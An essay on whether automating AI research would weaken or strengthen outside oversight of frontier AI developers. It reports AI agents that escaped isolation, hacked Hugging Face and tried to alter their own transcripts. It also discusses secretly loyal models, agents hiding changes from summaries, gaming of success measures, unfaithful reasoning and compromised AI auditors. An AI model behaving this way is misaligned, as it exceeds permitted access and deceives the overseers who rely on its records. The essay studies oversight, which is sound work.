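# Would automating AI production raise or lower society's oversight of frontier AI developers?

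## What automated AI production is and who oversees the developers today

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. AI production is the research, engineering, testing and release work that turns computing power, data and ideas into a new model. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but developers now hand a growing part of it to AI agents. These are programs built on a model that carry out tasks of many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. According to the *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

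Full automation, with no human intervention, is called recursive self-improvement. Near-automation is the stage just short of that, where AI does almost all of the work and a few people set goals and approve results. The industry is still some way from near-automation but is moving fast. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If near-automation arrives, it will change who knows what happens inside these companies and who can act on it.

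### From idea to release

Nobody has settled on one list of the steps in AI R&D. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists over sixty tasks in six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. At 3, the AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. On this scale, near-automation means a 4 or 5 on almost every task, with low ratings only for a few top-level decisions. Epoch AI acknowledges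 that the ratings are quite subjective, so the scale is more useful for defining terms than for measuring how close anyone is to automation.

People still largely decide what to try, which is the first stage of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's own researchers use AI, reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write. But Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. If this stage were nearly automated, a research director might ask for a cheaper way to train a model and get back forty ranked proposals, most of which no one else had read.

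Designing an experiment mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Running one can be as simple as starting the program, but for a large training run engineers must spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure and intervene while it runs, which they do partly by rule of thumb. Under near-automation, agents would do all of this, and nobody would read most of the code or watch the run. AI systems already help analyze results by drawing charts and looking for patterns across runs. Under near-automation, the remaining staff would read a summary of the analysis and decide whether to believe it.

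The developer then merges the winning ideas into its main training run. Anyone who reviews changes to that run knows roughly what is going into the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report what share of those changes a human expert reviews. Near-automation would push that share towards zero, or lead reviewers to approve changes without examining them.

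Testing matters for oversight as well as development, because test results are much of what outsiders get to see. An AI system that writes the tests, runs them and grades its own successor produces evidence that a regulator may later rely on. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model in this position could manipulate safety research or poison the training data of later models if it pursued aims its developers never intended or if an attacker had tampered with it.

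The last stage is release. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and leaders would presumably give up this decision last. But automation could take over the paperwork around it, such as incident reports and system cards, the public documents that describe a model and its tests. Models also matter before they are released. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* explains that developers often use new models for AI research before the public gets them. This is called internal deployment, and the more a company automates, the more its production depends on it.

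Epoch AI mentions in passing that AI researchers might not need to write memos of key takeaways, as human researchers do, if they have other ways of sharing findings with each other. But new board members, auditors and courts also read such memos. Some steps that look like overhead from inside the company are therefore the parts of its work that an outsider could follow.

### Internal and societal oversight

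Internal oversight is a developer's checking of its own research, staff and AI systems through code review, monitoring of agents, safety teams and sign-offs. It can include internal audit, a unit that evaluates whether the company's governance and risk controls work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that this unit reports directly to the board. Few AI developers seem to have one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave seven of twelve companies 0% for internal audit, which means that they have documented nothing, though they may still have one.

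Societal oversight is the ability of people outside a developer's leadership to learn what the developer is doing and to influence it. A developer can have excellent internal oversight and no societal oversight, for example if its chief executive monitors every agent in the company flawlessly but tells nobody the results. In practice, though, outsiders rely heavily on internal oversight. Much of the information that reaches them comes from internal checks, such as test results or incident logs, so a company that stops checking leaves less for others to find.

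### Who watches from outside, and who tells them

Charnock and colleagues group what outsiders need to know about internal models into four categories: what the models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards surround them, and how the company governs their use. Their specific questions include whether agents run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, what share of the computing power that runs models goes to internal ones, and roughly how many employees have access to them.

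Once a model is released, outsiders can learn some things about it without anyone's permission. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny as sources. They say that internal deployment generates no such signals and that information gets out only when the company chooses. This is slightly overstated, since employees also talk to outsiders. But outsiders do learn less about models used internally. Testing the public version does not provide the missing information, because the internal version may lack the usual safeguards and may have permissions that no customer gets, such as the power to launch training runs.

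**Staff.** Employees learn what a developer is doing through their own work, so they don't depend on anyone else for the information. They can take it to a reporter or a regulator, or speak in public. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Such a letter carries weight because its signatories work at the companies developing the technology. Even now, the number of people doing this work is not large. GovAI counts only thousands of researchers in frontier AI research and development.

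**Boards and investors.** Boards and investors both depend on the executives they supervise for information. Directors provide outside oversight only to the extent that they are independent of management, and even independent directors need an account of the risks that is unedited by management. Risk committees and internal audit exist to provide one. In the scoring of twelve developers, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each got 90% for a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. No other developer got more than 25%. Anthropic also has a body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Investors can withhold money, but they too rely largely on what executives show them.

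**Auditors and testers** need the most access, including to models, internal documents, logs, and staff who will answer questions. Developers grant this access largely by choice. Charnock and colleagues describe how an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. The government testers found ways around these filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

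This oversight is real and led to an improvement, but developers choose whether to allow it. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted part of it, which Mowshowitz (2026) complains about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AISI is the public body best placed to insist on oversight, but in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it disclaims any intention of mandating requirements for developers.

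**Regulators and courts.** Regulators need to know which systems exist inside a company, what they can do and what has gone wrong with them. Under the state laws that California and New York passed in 2025, regulators get developers' own risk summaries but not the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper found no independent mechanism in either law for verifying those summaries. Courts can see much more, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents and can hear its staff under oath, but only if someone knows enough to bring a case and does so.

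**Journalists.** Reporters need sources and documents, and they get them mostly from the people already listed. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME in October 2026, depended on someone else's report about how companies are working towards self-improving AI, which the magazine billed as "a rare look".

**Rivals.** Competitors want to know how good a developer's models are and how it made them. They study its products, hire its staff and have a strong incentive to expose false claims. But competition also limits what developers disclose through other channels. Developers withhold details of internal use partly because a competitor might learn of a new training run well before release. Charnock and colleagues add that public news of a big shift of computing power towards internal research could push competitors to speed up. Developers also have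 a more self-serving reason for secrecy, since admitting that their agents work with little human oversight invites scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and auditors in confidence. That seems sensible, but journalists and their readers would learn little more than they do now.

Nearly all of these channels depend on employees, who write the summaries that regulators read, answer auditors' questions, testify, talk to reporters and change jobs. A change in the number of employees, or in how much they know, would therefore affect even channels that do not formally involve staff.

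### Demand, capacity and the gap

How much oversight is enough depends on how much there is to oversee. Chan and colleagues say that an actor has oversight of AI research to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it. They then separate four quantities:

- *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the process needs. It rises with the error rate, with the speed and volume of the work, and with the stakes of each decision.
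- *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, which takes expertise, people and tools.
- *Achieved oversight* is what actually happens. It can fall well short of capacity, because checking costs time and money and companies may decide to forgo it.
- The *oversight gap* is demand minus achieved oversight.

Capacity does not appear in the subtraction. It only puts a ceiling on what anyone can achieve.

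Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer makes 100 changes a month to its training process that someone independent ought to check. The checkers have the capacity to check 90 but check only 80, leaving 20 unchecked. Then AI agents take over the engineering, and the number of such changes rises to 1,000 a month. With AI tools, the checkers could now check 900, but they check only 700 because management is in a hurry. Checking capacity has grown tenfold, but the number of unchecked changes has grown fifteenfold, to 300.

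If the checkers had used all of their new capacity, the share of changes they checked would have risen from 80% to 90%, but the gap would still have grown, to 100. It is not obvious whether that would be better or worse than the starting point. The number of missed changes matters if a single one can do serious damage, but the share is the better guide if the aim is to catch a pattern of bad conduct, since a large enough sample can reveal one. Real demand can't be counted in units like this. Chan and colleagues do not estimate its level, because people disagree about how much research speed to give up for safety. They ask only what would raise or lower it.

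### The question

Chan and colleagues define these terms for any overseer, including a developer's own staff. When the overseer is society at large, the question is whether, as AI production approaches near-automation, the gap between the oversight of developers that outsiders need and the oversight they achieve will be wider or narrower than it is today.

The oversight gap could widen because outsiders know less, since a company with forty employees has fewer people who might talk than one with four thousand. It could also widen because outsiders can do less with what they know, as when a regulator receives a perfect account of a decision a month after AI agents have acted on it. Finally, there could be more to oversee, even if outsiders see exactly what they see now. AISI thinks something like this has already begun. It wrote in October 2026 that progress had outpaced several of the practices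 for overseeing frontier systems, and that risks were now emerging during development. These three factors can change independently, so the gap could widen even if outsiders learn far more than they do today.

Pessimists hold that automating nearly all AI production would remove the workers through whom outsiders learn about developers and put pressure on them, leaving a few leaders with hardly any check. Optimists hold that AI workers leave much fuller records than human workers do and that AI auditors could read all of those records, so outsiders could see more of what developers do than ever before.

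## The argument that automation would weaken outside oversight

The pessimists' argument starts from the price of labour. It has seven premises:

1. AI labour will become cheaper than human staff for almost all of AI production, and eventually better.
2. Competition will punish a developer that keeps people in the work anyway.
3. When few people do the work, few can object to it, refuse to do it or tell outsiders about it.
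4. AI systems will also write the reports that boards, regulators and journalists depend on.
5. There will be far more to oversee, and people will understand less of it.
6. A handful of leaders is easier to threaten, bribe or replace than a large staff.
7. A government or faction can seize a company more easily if the company does not depend on its employees.

Together, these points imply that the oversight gap would widen, because outsiders would need to do more oversight than today and would achieve less. This could happen without anyone intending harm, since a board that wanted only cheaper and faster research could cause most of it without noticing.

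### Why developers would take people out of the work

Frontier developers pay their researchers and engineers a great deal. AI is expensive too, since each generation costs more to train than the last and the best models use a lot of computing power when they work on a problem for a long time. But a developer can train a skill into a model once and then run as many copies as its hardware allows, continuously. The price of a given level of skill also tends to fall fast after it first appears. GovAI estimates that if AI systems reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, a single frontier developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, which is more than any company could hire at any salary.

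Part of the argument is that competition would push AI companies to remove people who slow development down. Cheap AI alone would not have this effect, because a company could add AI workers and keep its staff. But if agents finish an experiment in twenty minutes and a person doesn't review it and approve the next one until the following morning, the project moves only as fast as that person. A rival without the approval step would pull ahead, and shareholders would start to question the step. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* likewise finds major incentives to remove people from the process, since the first company to automate stands to gain a decisive advantage. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, see no significant obstacle to doing so, because executives have wide latitude over how they run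 their companies.

Early on, automation could instead increase hiring. An engineer who gets five times as much done with AI is worth more to the company, which may therefore want more engineers. People can also still do things that AI can't. GovAI reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though they may need hours or days. Companies could also add many AI workers without dismissing anyone. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that the "workforces" of the leading companies would grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, the vast majority of them AI.

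Pessimists expect this phase to be short. AI research is hard to divide among more and more workers, so each extra researcher adds less than the one before, and soon an AI system could fill the new position for less money. That seems to describe near-automation correctly, but it doesn't establish how long the phase would last. A few extra years with a large and knowledgeable staff would matter a lot to outsiders.

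Competition is a good reason to expect that people will lose their place in the chain of decisions, but a weaker reason to expect that they will leave the company altogether. It pushes developers to cut whatever slows the work down or costs a lot. But a developer that spends billions on computing could easily afford fifty people who read whatever they like, ask awkward questions and have no power to hold anything up. Rivals would gain almost nothing by firing similar staff.

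### Staff who stay but no longer know

If people at AI companies lose their role in producing AI, that alone may be enough to weaken outside oversight. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told Canadian MPs that he had asked people at an AI company what they would do once they succeeded, according to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca. Some expected to click "accept suggestion" all day, and others looked forward to a holiday.

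An engineer who spends all day approving AI agents' work still has a salary and a staff pass but couldn't tell a reporter what the company trained last month. No manager has to plan this, because it happens gradually as agents take over debugging and then the design of experiments. Lawyers, marketers and account managers lose track too, since they learn what their company is building largely by talking to the people who build it. Executives, senior research directors and any government officials who work closely with the company will probably keep important roles the longest, and they are the people outsiders most need to check.

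The number of employees could therefore stay flat while the number of insiders, meaning people whose jobs give them first-hand knowledge, falls sharply. Insiders matter partly because they talk to outsiders, and even one can reach a large audience. Newton reports in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) that a young researcher's post about his resignation from Anthropic drew 159 million views. Insiders also argue with their managers and sometimes refuse instructions.

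Davidson and colleagues consider refusal a crucial check on power throughout history. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom can decline to help. One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when senior US Justice Department officials resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson adds the case of a military regime in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. He argues that sufficiently powerful AI could replace people who refuse to cooperate. *Extreme power concentration*, a later forum post, also treats the end of leaders' need for human labour as the main cause of concentration, more important than any lead one developer might gain through runaway research.

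These examples concern states, but the same thing could happen on a smaller scale inside a company. Davidson and colleagues imagine a developer that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well, but management argues that this would hurt productivity, and wins. After that, an executive with a plan that is legal but wrong no longer needs any engineers to agree to it.

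Employees may already be a weak check on their companies. Many own shares, so a scandal would cost them money. They often joined because they believed in the company's work, and they spend their days with others who believe in it too. Some have also had reason to fear speaking out. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a 2024 allegation by a group of whistleblowers that OpenAI had used hardball tactics, including restrictive nondisparagement terms, to keep workers quiet. If staff are a weak check today, automating their work would weaken oversight less than the pessimists suppose.

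Pessimists can reply that a leak takes only one person, so the number of employees matters more than how cautious the average employee is. The OpenAI group did come forward, and somebody is more likely to object the further a plan departs from what ordinary people would accept. This reply is convincing for flagrant wrongdoing but weak for a mistake that the entire staff shares. If everyone at a developer believes in the same flawed safety plan, having four thousand employees instead of forty provides little more protection.

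### Reports that AI systems write

Automating paperwork removes a human witness to omissions. An employee who drafts an incident report knows what happened and what her manager asked her to leave out. If an executive gives the same instructions to an AI system, the board may receive the same report, but no second person knows about the omission. The executive only has to present facts selectively, as companies already do in their announcements, without lying outright. He might even have a decent motive for playing down a new model's abilities, such as fear that the government would seize the model if it knew about them.

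The AI systems could also distort the record themselves. GovAI describes an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. People discovered the attempt, but if agents altered transcripts undetected, reports based on those transcripts could be inaccurate.

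Still, people are not always candid, and an AI system could write a fuller report than a busy employee would. The more important questions are who instructs the system and whether anyone else can compare its report with the underlying records. If the same few leaders control both the system and the records, boards and regulators have little basis for judging the report. Who wrote it hardly matters when an outside auditor has independent access to the records.

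### More to check and less understanding

Automation could widen the oversight gap even at a company that keeps its staff and wants to check everything, because it could increase the amount of oversight needed. Agents produce more work per hour than people do. According to Chan and colleagues, they may also make more mistakes, whether because they lack some ability, have learned to game their measures of success or were trained on data that an attacker poisoned. If AI progress speeds up, approving the next model could mean a much bigger jump in capability than it does now.

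Meanwhile, the people who check the work get worse at it. Someone who no longer writes code gradually loses the detailed knowledge that lets an engineer sense when something is wrong. Results may rest on mathematics that nobody on the staff has seen, and haste makes reviewers careless. This also limits what outsiders can learn, because an employee questioned under oath in court can't explain work she never understood.

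Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gives a rough estimate of how much text AI agents could produce. If 10,000 agents each produce 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second, they produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for forty hours a week get through about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week, so the agents write about ten thousand times as much as the people can read. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate of about 3.3-fold a year, the ratio reaches a million within four years. Lermen assumes a high speed for each agent, but at a tenth of that speed the agents would still write about a thousand times as much as the people could read.

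People don't need to read all of the AI systems' output, just as no one today reads everything that a thousand human researchers type. But someone has to choose the one part in ten thousand that people see, and in practice AI systems would do that. Lermen adds that people tend to stop double-checking a competent automated process once its first few rounds have come out right.

Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, describes a possible future in which a head of research reads an AI-written report on the next generation of models and receives another almost before finishing it. Her main point is that the companies intend this. OpenAI has announced strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI's chief scientist,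 Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, share some of her worry. Both put their names to GovAI's paper, which warns that people could lose the opportunities and the expertise to catch problems.

Automation must shrink the human attention available for each piece of work, but oversight could hold up if people directed that attention well. Piper therefore goes too far in concluding that automation necessarily means less and less human oversight. Chan and colleagues point out that staff who no longer have to write code could spend that time checking. They concede that companies might use the time to advance capabilities instead, which would leave still more to check.

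### Inserting a secret loyalty, with a full staff and with almost none

An AI system has a secret loyalty when someone has given it a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. They distinguish it from a system with a backdoor, which shows a few chosen behaviours in response to rare inputs. A secretly loyal system would pursue its master's interests flexibly, in unforeseen situations. In 2025 they judged that inserting a secret loyalty unnoticed would be very difficult, because researchers had trained only basic deception into models, and even that took a lot of technical work.

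Suppose ministries and banks use a company's models, and its chief executive wants the next one to give advice that favours him.

At a fully staffed company, the executive needs help. Somebody has to produce the training data, somebody else has to add it to the training run, and colleagues review the change. Testers may notice odd answers and ask about them. Several people will see any given change, and dozens or perhaps hundreds know enough about a major release to spot something wrong. He must recruit these people or deceive them, and anyone who refuses becomes a witness. He could split the job into harmless-looking pieces, but a reviewer might still ask what a particular dataset is for.

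Suppose the head of an AI developer has only five human colleagues left and tells his AI workforce to change a model's training. Agents generate the data, alter the training run, approve one another's changes and write the public documents. He doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the agents do the work and leave the change out of the summaries his colleagues read.

Someone who inserts a secret loyalty into an AI model may have to do it only once. According to Davidson and colleagues, the first insertion is the hardest, since other models in the company might detect it and oppose it. After that, secretly loyal systems do the development work and can build the same loyalty into each new generation. Copies of a single compromised model might make up the whole workforce. Several generations later, the loyalty could reach systems used in government or the military, even if the buyers tested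 them carefully and found nothing.

This argument holds only if AI agents would obey an executive whom human staff might refuse or report. Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and they foresee pressure on developers to make systems follow the law.

Giving a model a secret loyalty also only works if nobody detects it afterwards. Testers can try the model on enormous numbers of inputs and study its internal activity. Inserting the loyalty may also require training so unusual that anyone with access to the training data could easily spot it. But outside auditors may have weaker AI than the developer, and the developer may deny them access to the data and the model's internals. People who still oversee the development work have a better chance of noticing, so outsiders have a strong reason to care whether any such people remain.

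### Coercion and seizure

The executive in that example acted on his own initiative, but someone else could force him. One person is far easier to threaten or bribe than a whole company. The danger grows as control of an automated developer becomes more valuable, because that control would attract rival executives, politicians and foreign states. Those who start out in charge may not stay in charge, so confidence in a particular chief executive offers little reassurance. Isolation also harms judgement. A leader with a reckless plan for making a very powerful system safe might have AI assistants that flatter him and few colleagues to tell him he is wrong.

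A large staff also has weaknesses. Davidson and colleagues think it likely that major foreign adversaries will have insiders in each other's top AI projects, and a company with thousands of employees gives a spy agency more people to recruit. A small leadership is also easier to watch, and its members can't blame another department. Leaders might even restrain themselves, since a leader who can replace everyone with AI can see that he might be replaced too. Davidson and colleagues suggest that leaders who care enough about averting future tyranny may prefer clear rules against AI systems with personal loyalties, and they cite George Washington's decision not to seek a third term. Such restraint would be welcome, but outsiders would have to rely on the leaders' good character, and oversight should make that unnecessary.

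The argument about seizure is that automation would make a government or faction that took over a developer less dependent on its staff. Today it would get the buildings, the chips and the current models, but it would need the researchers to build the next models, and they could resign, work slowly or join a rival. Technology workers have already protested against military uses of their employers' products. At a nearly automated developer, whoever controlled the accounts that direct the AI agents would control production. The takeover could be open or consist of quiet pressure on three or four executives. GovAI similarly argues that automating a state's key functions could reduce the human support that anyone needs to seize or consolidate power.

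A regulator that forces its way into the development process to prevent an abuse of power could end up holding that power, which is a problem for anyone who wants governments to close the oversight gap. The public might gain influence over the company if the government answers to courts, a parliament and voters, but would lose influence if the government has escaped those checks.

An automated developer would still depend on outsiders, such as its electricity suppliers and chipmakers, but they would know little about what it does. Seizing control of one developer would give someone less power if others had similar technology, which is why GovAI counts the spread of capabilities among the things that could preserve checks on power. Pessimists doubt that other developers would keep up. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimated 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three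 years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. If that happened, a rival four months behind would trail the leader by about as much as GPT-2 trailed the first ChatGPT.

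## The argument that automation would preserve or strengthen outside oversight

Optimists accept much of the pessimists' account, but they expect cheap AI labour and the records it leaves to more than make up for the loss of people from the work. They make several independent arguments, so the others could still hold if one fails. But most of these arguments show only that a developer could monitor itself better, which helps outsiders only if some mechanism extends the benefit beyond the company.

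### Automation could make more people worth hiring

A developer that automates part of its research may want more people for the part that remains. In *O-Ring Automation*, the economists Gans and Goldfarb model a job as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply, so that one botched task spoils the whole product. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks, so when a machine takes over some of them, she spends more time on the others and does them better. Gans's essay for EIG, *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a radiologist who no longer has to sort routine cases and can spend more time on difficult diagnoses.

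Suppose an AI researcher spends five hours a week on each of ten tasks, and agents take over eight of them. She now has 25 hours for each of the other two, perhaps choosing what to try next and judging whether the results are sound. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, a better choice of experiment makes all the agents' later work more valuable, and the company might pay a great deal for someone who chooses well. Chan and colleagues cite this research as a reason to think that the number of researchers could stay high, or even rise, as long as some essential task still needs people.

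How many people a company hires also depends on how much research it wants. If each researcher gets five times as much done, a company that wants ten times as much research needs twice the staff, while one that wants three times as much needs 40% fewer people. AI companies want a lot more research, but they also need chips to run experiments on, and a new researcher adds little if there aren't enough chips.

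The pessimists' objection that AI research is hard to divide among many workers applies here too. GovAI notes that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work or struggle to tackle the most valuable problems in parallel. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a firm may cut its costs by letting AI run an unbroken chain of steps, even if people are better at some of them. Existing patterns of automation fit the paper's model, since AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also carries out the neighbouring ones. In AI research, a person's review between experiments is the sort of step that a firm would hand to AI in this way.

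An optimist can answer with what CSET calls the expanding-pie model, in which people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make, so they remain central even if research moves very fast. The experts at CSET's workshop disagreed about how far automation would go, and CSET doubts that new data could settle the matter in advance. But if people remain central, near-automation has not arrived. The model is therefore a reason to expect near-automation late or never, but it doesn't show that oversight would be good if near-automation came.

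Extra staff would strengthen outside oversight without any new law, since each employee is another possible witness. Oversight also depends on which employees stay. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when automation removes the simpler tasks in an occupation, less expert workers leave and wages rise for those who remain. A developer might end up with researchers who know more than today's but have more to lose by speaking out. The growth in staff may also be temporary, since employment growth in other industries has often come before a sharp fall.

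### AI workers could do the auditing

GovAI estimates that a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and some of these could work as auditors. Assigning one per cent of just one million to auditing would provide ten thousand auditors, probably more than the research staff of any developer today. They could check code, rerun experiments, search the next model for secret loyalties and draft reports for regulators. Lermen's worry that people could read only a ten-thousandth of what the agents write would not apply to AI auditors, because they would read as fast as other agents write.

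Chan and colleagues think automation could speed up the development of such tools, which might do the job better or more cheaply than people. They compare the tools to modern programming languages, which let people write more complex software than they could in machine code and still have it behave roughly as intended.

Even inexpensive AI auditors would need computing power. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that AI researchers compete with experiments for computing power. It argues that experiments are the bottleneck on progress, so a company should run no AI researchers unless their ideas are better than the best human's. AI auditors would use the same chips without producing new capabilities, so a company in a race would be tempted to run very few.

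A bigger problem is that the developer would choose the auditors, train them and tell them what to examine. An auditor told to skip the chief executive's projects would not find problems in them. If the auditors and the workers are copies of one compromised model, the auditors may approve behavior they are supposed to catch. A developer's good intentions would not solve this either. GovAI calls the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved challenge and adds that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee.

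Outsiders could avoid much of this by using their own AI auditor. A regulator could take a model from a rival company, write its instructions and read its findings before the developer did. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, and GovAI suggests giving citizens and civil society timely access to systems that can detect and document unlawful uses of AI. A developer might even give an AI auditor deeper access than a human one, because a human would remember what they saw. The developer could let the AI read everything, check that its report revealed no trade secrets and then delete that copy of the AI.

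Outsiders could also test the auditors. Chan and colleagues propose experiments in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage the company's research and counts how often its oversight catches the attempt. An outside body could plant mock violations, including some that appear to come from senior executives, without telling the developer where they are. Researchers have begun to run contests in which one team hides an objective in a model and another looks for it.

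An auditor could score well on such tests and still report everything except one person's secrets, especially if the developer's technology is well ahead of its overseers'. The argument for AI auditors is therefore most convincing when several developers are about equally advanced, so that outsiders can get a model about as good as the one they are examining.

### AI workers leave records, and people can watch them all the time

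Chan and colleagues argue that AI work is easier to audit than the same work by people because it leaves machine records such as logs, chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer) and activations (the numbers inside a model as it works). AI agents settle questions largely in text, which their developer can store, whereas human researchers may settle a question in a conversation that leaves no record and that they later remember differently. A developer can also monitor its agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor socially acceptable with human staff.

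The Hugging Face incident suggests how closely outsiders could examine the work of AI agents. GovAI's account of it draws partly on an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, into how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. No investigator could reconstruct the thinking of 1,200 employees in that way. But the agents also tried to tamper with their transcripts, which shows how such records could become unreliable.

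Machine records help society only if outsiders can read them and they reflect what happened. Developers have little reason to hand over logs full of trade secrets, and they can set those logs to be deleted automatically after a month. Even a complete log may mislead. According to Chan and colleagues, the explanations in a model's written reasoning can be misleading or made up after the fact, and AI systems that evade detection would leave a company's count of incidents too low. CSET adds that automated research would probably produce fewer outputs that people can understand.

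Some of these problems have technical remedies. A developer could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs with a regulator. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the logs later. It wouldn't prove that the original logs were complete or accurate. To check that, an auditor could compare several kinds of record, such as what an agent wrote about an experiment, the code it ran and the results. Forging all of them consistently is much harder than leaving something out of a memo.

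An employee who sees something wrong can call a reporter that evening, but outsiders learn nothing from even perfect records until somebody with access decides to search them. Unless someone outside the company has standing permission to search, the records mainly give the developer's leaders a better view of their own company.

### Staff could spend the time they save on oversight

Staff who no longer write code or run experiments could check the agents' work and decide what the agents should do next. This would require management to give them a lot of time for it, and they would have to stay good enough at research to do it.

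Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a thousand researchers each spend a tenth of their hours on checking, the equivalent of 100 full-time checkers. Automation then frees half of everyone's time, and management assigns all of it to checking, which raises the total to 600. If the company also produces ten times as much work, each piece of work still gets 40% less human checking than before.

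Few companies would spend the time that automation saves on oversight, since they could use it to speed up research instead. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, describes the same choice in other organisations, which can use the hours saved to take on more projects or move the staff elsewhere. It also cites older research finding that automation can leave people with the difficult work of monitoring and stepping in, so the remaining checks may be harder than those AI takes over. CSET concludes that researchers could in principle oversee AI's contributions closely, but that in practice oversight would probably decline.

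Outsiders could at least find out how researchers spent their time. Chan and colleagues propose software that tracks this, including the hours spent reviewing AI output. A government could go further and require a minimum amount of human review. Staff could satisfy such a rule by approving work without reading it, so a regulator would also need to know how many defects reviewers miss. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring this too.

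If a company did move its people into oversight, outsiders would almost automatically be better able to oversee the company. The 600 checkers in the example would have the job of knowing what is going wrong. They would make better witnesses than engineers who each saw only a small part of a training run, provided that the company did not pick them for their willingness to keep quiet.

### Leaders may hold back

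Executives might decide not to automate away the people who can check them, either out of conscience or because they fear being replaced themselves. Davidson and colleagues describe that fear using the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose a society's rules without knowing what place they will have in it. A leader who doesn't know who will end up in charge has a selfish reason to want strong checks on whoever it is.

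A leader loses this reason for restraint once he feels sure of winning. That is most likely to happen when his company is far ahead, which is also when outsiders would most need the checks. Competition also discourages restraint, since a leader who keeps people involved may lose to one who doesn't.

A rule that binds every company would remove that disadvantage, and some senior people at the developers seem to want one. The GovAI paper that Pachocki and Clark put their names to recommends that policymakers consider placing independent auditors inside certain AI companies. Signing a proposal commits them to little, though, and neither company has to accept such auditors until a government requires it.

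The optimists' case only requires leaders to hold back until others have set up checks that no single executive can remove. Davidson and colleagues give government oversight and technically enforced terms of service as examples, and they want developers' security to be strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with models. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many other safeguards on the way to seizing power. Restraint therefore matters most early on, while it can still help put more durable checks in place.

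### How internal gains could reach the public

Some improvements inside AI companies would benefit outsiders even if they didn't know about them. Chan and colleagues suggest that more capable AI systems might make fewer errors than people do, which would leave fewer errors to catch. But reliability wouldn't prevent bad decisions by a company's leaders, and AI workers that never made mistakes would carry out a chief executive's reckless plan more efficiently.

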